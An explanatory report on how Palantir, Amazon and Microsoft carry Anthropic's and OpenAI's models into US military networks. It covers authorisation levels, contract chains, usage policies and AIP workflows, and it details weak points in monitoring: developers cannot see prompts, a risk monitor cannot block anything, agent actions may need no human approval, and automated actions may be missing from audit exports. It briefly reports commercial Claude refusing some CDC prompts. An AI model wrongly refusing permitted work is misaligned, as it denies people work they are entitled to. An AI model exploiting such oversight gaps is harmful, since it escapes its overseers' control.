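# How software integrators and cloud companies bring frontier AI models into militaries

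## The companies between an AI developer and a military user

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and a few other companies train such models, mostly for civilian customers. Armed forces use the same models, or close variants, to analyse intelligence, run simulations, plan operations and conduct cyber operations. Soldiers and analysts rarely get a model directly from the company that trained it. Usually, one or more other companies run the model on their servers, connect it to military data or hold the contract with the government. Sometimes one company does all three.

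The developer is the company that trains the model. The host is the cloud company whose servers run the model, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. An integrator connects the model to a customer's data and tools inside the integrator's own software. The best-known integrator in defence is Palantir, a US data-analysis company. An intermediary is any company between the developer and the military user, including resellers and weapons makers. One company can fill two roles. Palantir also hosts some open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them.

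Claude, Anthropic's model, reached the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) through a chain of this kind. It ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and staff used it through Palantir's interfaces, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026) that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). In early 2026 the government tried to bar Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that neither side disputes that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.

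### One question on a secret network

Suppose an analyst at a US regional command has sixty reports from the past three days on a secret network: patrol logs, summaries of intercepted calls, and notes on satellite images. She wants to know which mention fuel trucks moving towards a certain depot, and whether any contradict each other. In this example, Palantir is the integrator, Amazon is the host and Claude is the model. The example is tamer than the Palantir demonstrations that Wired described and NDTV summarised, in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst then puts questions to a chatbot.

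She types her question into Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to an organisation's data and actions. The software identifies her from her login and searches only the reports she has permission to see. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* lists access controls and auditing among the platform's features. At this point, an audit log would typically record who asked, when, and which reports the software opened.

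AIP then assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will process, from standing instructions, her question and the relevant passages from the reports. The prompt passes through a relay where Palantir says it applies rate limits, data governance and usage tracking. So the integrator's software can hold the fullest record of the exchange before the model responds.

The prompt next reaches Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon runs other companies' models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts owned and run by its Bedrock team. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see logs, prompts or answers. Full logging of requests and answers is off by default. AWS says the customer can turn it on and then owns the logs. The customer is whoever holds the Amazon account, which may be the military or the integrator,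 depending on the contracts.

If the model is Claude Gov, Anthropic's line for national security users, a small monitor also records a risk score for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The answer returns to the analyst through Palantir's software, and Palantir can log that too. Anthropic does not see the exchange. In a filing to a federal appeals court, which Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no "kill switch".

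Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to three recent Claude models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2). Amazon therefore keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its employees may review them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Approved customers can get an exemption. Palantir promises its customers that outside hosts discard their data as soon as the model has answered. Its catalogue as of November 2026 includes no Fable model, which fits that promise, though Palantir does not give a reason. These terms cover the companies' general services, and a secret cloud region may work differently.

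### What "configuration" covers

Two analysts who both use "Claude" may be using quite different systems. Somebody has to choose the version, the system prompt, any fine-tuning, the safety filters, and the data and tools the model can use. Together, these choices make up the model configuration.

A deployed Claude model stays unchanged until Anthropic trains a new model to replace it. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement before it goes into use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. The developer therefore decides which versions exist but not which one an analyst gets. In Palantir's AIP, the customer's administrators choose among model families, but the cloud host limits their options. As of November 2026, Palantir offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to government customers through Azure for three grades of data sensitivity, but through Amazon for only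 two of them.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the software places ahead of every question. In the analyst's case, it might tell the model to answer only from the attached reports and to cite report numbers. Whoever builds the application writes the prompt, usually the integrator or a military team using the integrator's tools, and the analyst may never see it.

Fine-tuning is extra training on chosen examples. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and therefore its behavior. A developer can fine-tune a model before delivery, and a customer can retrain its own private model inside AIP. The version a customer uses can affect which prompts the model refuses. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix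 the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the agency's use of commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. It is unclear how much of the difference between the two comes from training and how much from filters.

Safety filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. On commercial Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only the monitor and its risk scores.

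The last two items, data access and tool access, probably matter most for what an answer can lead to, and the integrator and its customer control both. Data access determines what the model can draw on. Palantir organises a customer's data in what it calls an ontology, a map of the things an organisation deals with and the links between them, and Palantir's *AIP architecture* lists supplying that context to models among the platform's main functions. Sixty patrol reports give a model little to draw on, and adding phone records or live drone video would change what it can be used for. Tool access determines which other programs the model can operate. A model with only a search tool can at worst give the analyst a wrong answer, but if it can also send surveillance requests to a drone unit, a wrong answer can move an aircraft. Palantir's *AIP capabilities* describes tools for building agents,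 which carry out tasks in several steps, and automations that run across an organisation's work.

### Impact levels, authorisations and air gaps

Companies must meet security requirements before they can install a model on a military network. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's communications, sets the rules for clouds that hold military data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts these clouds into four impact levels according to how sensitive their data may be. The levels build on FedRAMP, the US government's common programme of security checks for cloud services.

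| Impact level | Data | Starting point for the security checks | Usual connection for Pentagon users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and some low-sensitivity unclassified data | FedRAMP Moderate | Public internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus Pentagon controls | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus Pentagon controls | NIPRNet |
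| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High, plus controls for classified systems | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network |

DISA's scale stops at Secret, and the intelligence agencies offer approved clouds for work classified above that. The 2025 guide has no "Impact Level 7", though some accounts of the Pentagon's 2026 agreements with AI companies, such as the one by Live in the Future, mention such a level for top-secret work.

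Approval takes two steps. DISA first assesses a cloud service and grants it a provisional authorisation, which covers only that service, not the whole company. An official on the military side then accepts the risk of putting specific data into the service for a specific purpose, and grants an authority to operate. From level 4 upwards, a part of the Pentagon must also sponsor the company's application. At level 6, the whole infrastructure must be separate from the company's other systems, and only a company already under contract to a federal agency may provide it.

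Security approval is slow for an AI developer. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which permits a company to support classified work. Anthropic received authorisation for impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. But defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since 2024, and the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, also through those platforms, since March 2025.

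DISA's rules make such a route attractive. A service that runs on another company's authorised cloud inherits that cloud's security compliance, although the service itself still needs an assessment. If the cloud loses its authorisation, the service may lose its own too. Palantir's FedStart product uses this inheritance to let other software companies run their services inside Palantir's existing authorisation. *Platform Guide*, a personal handbook and therefore a weak source, estimates that FedStart cuts a wait of 18 to 24 months to weeks or months, and dates Claude's arrival on FedStart to April 2025.

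Air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet, are another reason developers need partners. A developer normally serves its model from machines it controls or rents, so it receives every question and can filter the traffic or replace the model at any time. It can't do this on an air-gapped network. Someone has to bring a copy of the model inside and run it there, and records leave only if a person with the right clearance releases them. The developer therefore needs a partner that already has machines, cleared staff and contracts on the inside, as Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir did before ChatGPT existed.

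### The contract terms

The prime contractor holds the contract with the government, and subcontractors supply the prime. An AI developer that reaches the government through other companies is often a subcontractor. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, internal State Department messages included an instruction to "strip them out as a sub". A reseller sells other companies' products to agencies and takes on much of the purchasing work. Carahsoft, a reseller, offers defence agencies help with buying approved cloud services and helps vendors with the security rules.

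An other transaction agreement is a US government contract used for prototypes and exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. It suits companies that have never sold to the government and have no department for doing so.

A usage policy is the developer's or host's written rules for what customers may do with a model. The Pentagon's platform partners agreed to a version of Anthropic's policy looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

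A flow-down clause is a term that each party must repeat in its contract with the next party in the chain. DISA relies on these clauses for security. The prime contractor must include all the security requirements in its subcontracts and is responsible for its suppliers' compliance. These obligations pass from the government down to the suppliers. A developer's usage policy has to pass in the opposite direction, up through the integrator to the military user, and it binds each party only if every contract between that party and the developer repeats it.

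### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

In any of these arrangements, different companies often sign the contract, configure the model, and have the ability to see or stop a particular use. In the analyst's case, Palantir might hold the prime contract, with Anthropic and Amazon as its suppliers. Palantir's engineers and the military's administrators would set the prompt, the data and the tools. Either group could probably read her question afterwards, and either could cut off her access to the model. Anthropic could do neither. If it learned of a breach of its policy, it could complain to Palantir, refuse to supply the next version, or sue.

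Armed forces publish little about these arrangements, and the available evidence varies in what it can prove. Redacted contracts show exact wording, and often the parties, dates and price. They do not show whether anyone kept to the terms, and a blacked-out passage may contain an important exception.

Company announcements are reliable evidence that a partnership exists, but much less reliable evidence of how important it is. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and that the Pentagon used Claude widely for "mission-critical applications". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published this a day before a Pentagon deadline in a contract dispute, when he had a strong reason to stress how much the military relied on Claude.

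Sworn court filings are stronger evidence, because a false statement can lead to prosecution and the other side has a motive to challenge it. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's lack of access after deployment comes from such filings, and in court the government backed away from its earlier claim that the company had a back door. However, "undisputed" means only that the opponent offered no contrary evidence, not that an independent engineer inspected the system. The findings also concern only one developer's models.

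Anonymously sourced reporting is often the only evidence of what a model did in an actual operation. Officials who talk to reporters choose what to reveal and are frequently on one side of the dispute. Several articles that seem to confirm one another may also trace back to the same person. BGR, for example, takes its account of the dispute partly from Axios and Semafor, and Axios quoted an unnamed official.

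## 2023 to 2025: OpenAI's models reach the Pentagon through Microsoft Azure

In June 2023 Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models to US government agencies, seven months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. Microsoft could do this because it sells the models as its own product, Azure OpenAI Service. People who use ChatGPT or connect their software directly to OpenAI have an account with OpenAI and accept its usage policy. Azure OpenAI customers instead have a contract with Microsoft, accept its terms and send their prompts to copies of the models that Microsoft runs. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024 (The Intercept, 2024) and held broad commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*.

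In the first government version, an agency kept its applications and data in Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for public bodies, while the models stayed in the ordinary commercial cloud. Only the queries crossed between them, over Microsoft's encrypted network, according to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* (2023). Microsoft decided which customers could use the service, filtered content, and apparently logged prompts and answers unless it approved a customer's request to turn logging off. It advised government customers to make this request so that no record of their prompts would remain in the commercial cloud. It also told them not to fine-tune the models on controlled unclassified information.

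Microsoft could turn a customer away, relax the filters or keep a record of prompts. Its description of the service mentions no role for OpenAI in these decisions. Microsoft later moved the models into Azure Government itself, and its *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government* promised customers that OpenAI would have no access to their training data. For the top-secret version, Microsoft extended the promise to prompts and answers.

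### The 2023 trials

OpenAI's usage policies in 2023 prohibited "military and warfare" uses and weapons development. Wired reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023 despite the ban (Gizmodo, *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*). According to Wired, OpenAI employees discovered the experiments and also saw Pentagon officials walking through the company's San Francisco offices (Mint, *Pentagon quietly began testing OpenAI models in 2023 despite military ban*). Staff were reportedly unsure whether the ban covered use through Microsoft (The Hans India). When OpenAI changed the policy in January 2024, many employees reportedly learned of it from the press, and executives addressed it later at a company meeting.

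These details come from Wired's sources. Gizmodo, Mint and The Hans India repeat Wired's article, so they don't independently confirm it. An official's visit to an office is also weak evidence, since companies and governments talk for many reasons.

Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed to Wired that the US government gained access to Azure OpenAI in 2023, and said that Microsoft's own terms of service govern the product. He did not say whether or when the Pentagon had access, only that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, spoke of wanting "a seat at the table" in national security and said the company had been transparent with its employees. That claim is hard to reconcile with employees reading about the policy change in the news. In the statements that Mint quotes, she neither confirmed nor denied the trials.

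Older evidence, independent of Wired, dates from June 2023, when Bloomberg reported that the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon body that collects and shares military research, would experiment with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's new service. Data Center Knowledge reprinted the article, and Vice noted that an official at the center had confirmed the plan. Part of the Pentagon had therefore said publicly that it intended to test the models while the ban was in force. There is no public account of what it then did. Someone could argue that searching research papers is not "warfare", but the ban also covered "military" use.

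Microsoft was meanwhile proposing more sensitive uses. On 17 October 2023 one of its technology specialists gave a presentation called "Generative AI with DoD Data" at Los Angeles Air Force Base. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* first drew attention to the slides. According to The Intercept (2024), they came from a Pentagon "AI literacy" seminar hosted by the Space Force and presented ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E as tools for tasks from document analysis to machine maintenance. One suggestion was to use DALL-E's images to train battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow and direct a fight. Microsoft said it had made the suggestion but had not put it into practice, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had no part in the presentation and had sold none of its tools *directly* to the US military, which does not rule out the Pentagon using them through Microsoft.

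### The policy change and the classified clouds

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses but kept its ban on using its technology for weapons. A week later, reports appeared that the company was working on software projects for the Pentagon (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*).

Microsoft had started preparing OpenAI's models for classified customers long before that, while OpenAI's public rules still shut out military customers. On 7 May 2024 it announced that it had installed GPT-4 in its air-gapped Azure Government Top Secret cloud after about 18 months of work, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024). The work therefore began around November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out and more than a year before OpenAI lifted its ban.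 Some of those months may have gone into general engineering, and the cloud also serves intelligence agencies outside the military.

After the model was installed, nobody could use it on secret material yet. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told DefenseScoop (*Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024) that he could not predict when the government would accredit the tool, because the government controls that process. Once it was accredited, he said, customers could fine-tune GPT-4, add their own data and build their own workflows on top, which would leave most of the model configuration to them.

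| Date | Step | Data the service could handle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2023 | Agencies can query GPT-3 and GPT-4 in Microsoft's commercial cloud | Unclassified, if the agency grants its own authorisation |
| Late 2023 | Microsoft runs the models inside Azure Government | Unclassified |
| 7 May 2024 | Microsoft announces GPT-4 in its air-gapped top-secret cloud | None until accreditation |
| 12 August 2024 | The service joins Azure Government's FedRAMP High authorisation | Sensitive unclassified data held by civilian agencies |
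| 3 September 2024 | Microsoft announces DISA's approval at impact levels 4 and 5 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 16 January 2025 | Microsoft announces authorisation in the top-secret cloud | Top secret |
| Early February 2025 | DISA authorises impact level 6 | Secret |
| January 2026 | Microsoft adds GPT-5.2 to both classified clouds | Secret and top secret |

Microsoft's posts support these dates, with small discrepancies. The post on the move into Azure Government is undated but describes the White House's October 2023 AI order as recent. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) dates the FedRAMP High approval to August 2024, but a later post dates both that approval and the Pentagon's to September. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) reports the top-secret approval and agrees with what Shaw told Wired. The level 6 approval followed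 within weeks, though Microsoft announced it only in April, in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). The GPT-5.2 release appears in *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* on D365 Hub, a feed that copies Microsoft's posts.

At the time of the 2023 trials, DISA had not yet approved the service for anything above the lowest impact level. Unless an official granted a special exception, Pentagon staff could properly have tested it only on public or low-sensitivity data. Nothing in secondhand reports of Wired's account suggests otherwise.

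It also complicates the claim, common during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and repeated by Gizmodo in March 2026, that Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared to operate in the military's classified systems. By then Microsoft had held authorisation to run OpenAI's models on secret and top-secret data for about a year. The claim can still be true of companies, since the approvals belonged to Microsoft's cloud and not to OpenAI, but it is misleading about models. Authorisation also doesn't show how much the models were used, and Microsoft has published no figures on how many people in the classified clouds ever sent GPT-4 a prompt.

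### What the Pentagon bought

The best-documented purchase is by US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which directs American military operations on most of the continent. The Intercept obtained a procurement document dated 30 September 2024 in which AFRICOM explained why it wanted to buy cloud services directly from Microsoft without seeking another supplier, and called access to OpenAI's technology "essential" to its mission. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) described this as the first confirmed OpenAI purchase by a combatant command, one of the Pentagon's headquarters for military operations.

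The contract was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, under which the Pentagon buys cloud services from Microsoft and three competitors. Its $9 billion figure is a ceiling for the whole arrangement, so it does not show what AFRICOM paid. Microsoft was the seller, and OpenAI was not a party to the purchase. The command could add OpenAI's models to an existing cloud order much as it might add more storage.

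The stated purpose was "unified analytics for data processing", which could cover anything from personnel records to surveillance reports. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who had earlier done safety evaluations for OpenAI, called the purchase "extremely alarming". She argued that such tools "consistently fabricate outputs" and that the buyers showed little awareness of the risk in critical settings. Her objection concerns the reliability of 2024 models. The document does not make clear whether anyone at AFRICOM planned to check the outputs before acting on them.

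Other purchases are hard to find because OpenAI's name need not appear in the contracts. Fortune counted 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI in October 2024, each worth between $4 million and $60 million. None named OpenAI as the contractor, but Lazzaro pointed out that OpenAI might be working under a different prime contractor. *Azure OpenAI Service usage at the Department of Defense* (Wiggers, 2024), a Freedom of Information Act request sent to the Pentagon in September 2024, still had no expected completion date in 2025.

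Microsoft's list of partners includes companies that add another step between OpenAI and the military. Palantir, after announcing a partnership with Microsoft in August 2024, was among the first companies to use Azure OpenAI in the secret and top-secret clouds. Scale AI, which prepares and tests models, joined Microsoft to build planning tools for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Andworx, a smaller firm with a Top Secret facility clearance, builds the service into simple office applications for the Pentagon and other agencies. An AFRICOM officer is two contracts away from OpenAI, while an officer using one of these partners' products is usually three contracts away. Foreign armed forces also used this route. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) found a steep wartime rise in the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology.

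Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, wrote in 2026 that "layers of opacity" would severely hinder efforts to understand what military AI does in war. These purchases support her claim, at least for outsiders. OpenAI probably faces the same problem, because it has no access to the prompts and may learn who the users are only if Microsoft shares its customer list.

### Azure stops being the only route

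In 2024, OpenAI began looking for its own ways to reach the Pentagon. By October it had a partnership with the reseller Carahsoft, hoping to win Pentagon work, and in December it announced another with the weapons maker Anduril. In June 2025 it launched OpenAI for Government, which included a pilot with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under a contract worth up to $200 million that OpenAI held directly.

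In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement. The new terms reportedly let OpenAI offer its programming interface to US national security customers on any cloud, not only Azure. If so, the revision removed an obstacle to selling through Amazon or another host. OpenAI's direct business with the Pentagon had already started with a pilot in June 2025, and it is unclear how that pilot fitted with Azure's earlier exclusive rights.

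Reaching the Pentagon directly took OpenAI longer than going through Microsoft. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a customised ChatGPT for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of approved unclassified tools only on 31 August, after months of security testing. Microsoft had received the equivalent approval two years earlier. It could also offer GPT-5.2 at the secret and top secret levels before OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified systems at the end of February 2026.

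Selling directly also meant that OpenAI had to negotiate how the Pentagon could use its models. The Pentagon asked for the right to put ChatGPT to "all lawful uses", which meant that OpenAI could not set its own limits on acceptable use, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI had not had to accept or refuse such a request when the military bought through Azure, because those purchases were governed by Microsoft's terms.

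### Was it a loophole?

Poulson argues that Microsoft's October 2023 slides proposed uses that would violate OpenAI's ban. That is true if the ban applied to the models wherever they ran. But the Pentagon's contract was with Microsoft, so OpenAI's ban could bind a Pentagon user on Azure only if Microsoft had promised OpenAI to pass it on or if Microsoft's own terms contained a similar ban.

Microsoft's own terms probably did not ban military use, since the company was openly marketing the service to the Pentagon. Whether Microsoft had promised OpenAI to restrict such use depends on the licence between them, which none of the accounts of the trials quotes. The circumstantial evidence suggests it had not. Microsoft announced the government service on its public blog, a Pentagon official confirmed the planned tests to Bloomberg, and no account describes OpenAI objecting. If OpenAI had a contractual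 right to stop the sales, it either chose not to use that right or used it without leaving a trace. Most likely, OpenAI's ban never applied to Azure and nobody broke a rule.

"Loophole" is still a fair description of how the policy looked to the public. Anyone who read OpenAI's usage page in 2023 would have concluded that armed forces could not use GPT-4. According to Wired's sources, even people inside the company did not know whether this was true. The Intercept consulted two technology scholars, Lucy Suchman and Sarah Myers West, in January 2024. Both cited Microsoft, a major defence contractor that resold OpenAI's software, as the reason not to rely on the policy's wording alone. OpenAI could have added a sentence to the page saying that the rules did not cover Azure.

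A flow-down clause would have settled the legal question but would have been hard to enforce. OpenAI could not see what Azure customers typed, so it would have relied on Microsoft, which was selling the service to the military, to notice and report military use.

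## 2024: Claude enters classified networks through Palantir and Amazon

Anthropic publicly joined the deal that took Claude onto secret networks, whereas Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to the Pentagon in its own name. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 in AIP, Palantir's platform for language models, running on Amazon's cloud. Claude had gone live there earlier that month. The announcement made clear that Anthropic had agreed to military customers, which people disputed in OpenAI's case. But Anthropic's control over what those customers did depended mostly on how the three companies had divided the work.

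### The November 2024 arrangement

In their joint release, Palantir and Anthropic listed what agencies could do with Claude: process large amounts of complex data, find patterns and trends, review and prepare documents, and get help with decisions in "time-sensitive situations". The list doesn't mention weapons or targets, though help with decisions could include choosing a target. Anthropic's more specific terms of service allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, the identification of covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and advance warning of possible military activities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*. But much intelligence analysis ends up in target lists, and it is unclear how much of that work Anthropic meant to allow.

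The only performance figures in the release were about an American insurer. Palantir said the company had used 78 AI agents, built with AIP and Claude, to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours. Palantir chose this example itself, and a mistaken insurance decision is much easier to reverse than a strike on the wrong target.

Claude ran on Amazon SageMaker, a general service for running machine-learning models, inside a Palantir environment accredited at impact level 6. The release does not mention the model's weights (its trained parameters), but on a secret network they were almost certainly stored on servers inside that environment. The companies described SageMaker as "fully managed", which normally means that Amazon maintains the servers. They did not say whether Palantir's engineers could copy the weights or who would install new versions.

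Amazon had already opened a cloud region for the intelligence agencies' top-secret work in 2014 and another for secret work in 2017. Anthropic had also put some Claude models into GovCloud, Amazon's region for sensitive but unclassified government work, in the summer of 2024.

Palantir and Amazon each held DISA's accreditation at that level, and Anthropic relied on theirs. Anthropic received its own accreditation, for lower levels, seven months later. The top-secret version of Claude that government staff later used probably depended on separate approvals from the intelligence agencies.

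The companies published no contract terms. The Army contracted with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning platform, so Anthropic supplied Palantir rather than the Army directly. Amazon's role is less clear. Palantir may have paid for the servers, or an agency may have used its own Amazon account, and who held Amazon's logs would depend on the arrangement. Axios observed in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that companies already used to the government's contracting requirements had an advantage as agencies rushed to adopt AI.

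### How AIP connects a model to data and actions

Palantir's public manuals describe the version of AIP that it sells to all customers in 2026. The military version may differ, and the 2024 version probably did less, but the manuals are the best public guide to how AIP's parts fit together and who controls each one.

Before a model can do anything useful, someone has to organize the customer's data into an ontology. Palantir's *Core concepts* compares an ontology to a set of tables. An object type, such as "vehicle" or "patrol report", corresponds to a table. Each vehicle is a row, and its properties, such as position or the time a patrol last saw it, are columns. A link type joins two tables, for example connecting a fuel truck to the report that mentioned it or to the depot it was approaching.

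An action type defines a change that a user may make, such as marking a vehicle as confirmed, and any side effects, such as an alert to another unit. An ordinary table has no equivalent. The customer's data staff or Palantir's engineers would usually build all this. Roles determine who can see or change each part.

When a model queries the data, it receives objects with defined meanings instead of raw columns. *Platform Guide* calls this Palantir's answer to hallucination. It probably makes a model less likely to mistake a column of dates for a column of distances. The model can still draw the wrong conclusion from correct records, and the ontology does not correct errors in the records themselves, such as a patrol's misidentification of a truck.

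The next step is choosing a model from Palantir's catalogue, where each new model starts as "experimental". According to Palantir's *Model Catalog*, the company promotes a model to "stable" once it performs well enough and can handle enough requests. The model's provider sets its retirement date, after which any workflow that relies on the model stops working until someone moves it to another one. The retirement date is therefore one of the few things in AIP that a developer can influence, though it is unclear how a developer would enforce it on a secret network that it cannot reach.

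Within that catalogue, the customer's administrators can switch each family of models on or off, or limit it to particular organisations. They can also restrict AIP itself to certain groups of users. Before enabling a family, they must accept its terms, according to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*. This is one way a developer's usage policy could reach a military customer, but one administrator accepts the terms for everyone, and the analyst who types the questions may never see them. Once a customer has accepted a supplier's terms, Palantir may switch on further eligible model families under the same terms. If legal, geographical or technical limits rule a model out, only Palantir's support staff can make it available. Customers can also add their own models, but only administrators can do this, according to Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP*.

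Switching off a model family breaks every workflow that uses it, so a customer that has built hundreds of workflows around Claude has a good reason to keep it, whatever the customer thinks of Anthropic. AIP has a tool for replacing the model in many workflows at once, but someone would still have to check that each workflow works with the new model.

The builder of a workflow decides what the model reads and what it is supposed to do. In AIP Logic, Palantir's workflow tool, the builder connects blocks that each take an input and pass on an output. One type of block sends a prompt to a model. Palantir's *Blocks* gives the example of an assistant that reads a customer's complaint, looks for similar complaints in old emails and recommends one solution. Other blocks repeat a step for every item in a list or choose between two paths.

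An intelligence unit could use the same blocks to extract each vehicle sighting from sixty patrol reports and flag those near a certain depot. A Palantir engineer or a staff officer could build this workflow, since it requires no code. AIP also lets builders write test cases and compare several models on them, so a unit could check whether a new version of Claude still finds the vehicles.

A model in AIP can open a file or change a record only by requesting a tool, and AIP carries out the request if the person who started the workflow has permission for it. The builder chooses the tools, which can look up objects, apply actions to them, or run calculations or code. Agents can also trigger operations in other Palantir applications or stop to ask the user for clarification.

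Palantir tells builders that the permission check filters what the model reads but not what it writes. Suppose an officer who can see intercepted calls asks for a summary, and the workflow saves it where her whole headquarters can read it. Colleagues without access to the intercepts can then read what was in them, unless the builder has marked the summary as restricted. Palantir advises builders to add such markings. On a secret network, some material is open to only a few of the people with the right clearance, so a missing marking could expose a source.

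The builder of an agent also chooses whether it needs human approval to make changes. According to Palantir's *Tools*, the agent can either apply a change automatically or wait for the user to confirm it. A reply in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a thread on Palantir's developer forum, explains that in the second case the agent fills in the details and the user can correct them before agreeing. Users who review many completed forms in a day may not read each one closely.

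Workflows that run without a user present can also either apply changes at once or hold them as proposals for review. Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* recommends review for consequential or ambiguous actions, and warns that without it a mistaken change could spread through operational data "at scale". The reviewer can read the reasons for the proposal and a log of the model's steps. However, open proposals are visible for only 24 hours, and only to the person who created the automation, who may also have written the instructions that caused the mistake. A military version might assign review differently, but the customer would still have to choose to use review.

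AIP records all of this in its audit logs. Palantir explains that one category of entry covers each use of a language model and includes the full prompt and response. Palantir's *Audit logs* states that the customer's administrators can export the logs within about 15 minutes. The logs are append-only, so users cannot rewrite old entries, but Palantir says in *Monitor audit logs* that its support staff can help remove information when the law requires it. Builders have a separate record for finding faults, which keeps seven days of runs, according to Palantir's *AIP observability*.

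Each organisation's export contains the entries for its own users, and AIP usually does not attribute the actions of non-human accounts to any organisation. The actions of an automation that runs under such an account might therefore be recorded in Palantir's archive but missing from the customer's export. This matters to an investigator who wants to know whether a person or a program changed a target's status.

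Anthropic takes no part in this record-keeping. Before Palantir adds a model, it obtains technical and contractual guarantees that keep prompts and answers private from the outside host. Companies normally ask for such guarantees to protect trade secrets, but on a military system the guarantees prevent the developer from finding out whether the customer is following the developer's policy.

### The Maven Smart System

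Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone footage automatically. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then stepped in, though it has only ever done part of the project's work. ECS Federal, a government services company, was the primary support contractor from September 2017 and received more than $364 million from three research contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that shows the project's results, and much else, on one screen.

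The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published much of what outsiders know about the platform. Its paper *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In 2024 the system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources. Such systems can combine drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts moved between unconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said staff spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

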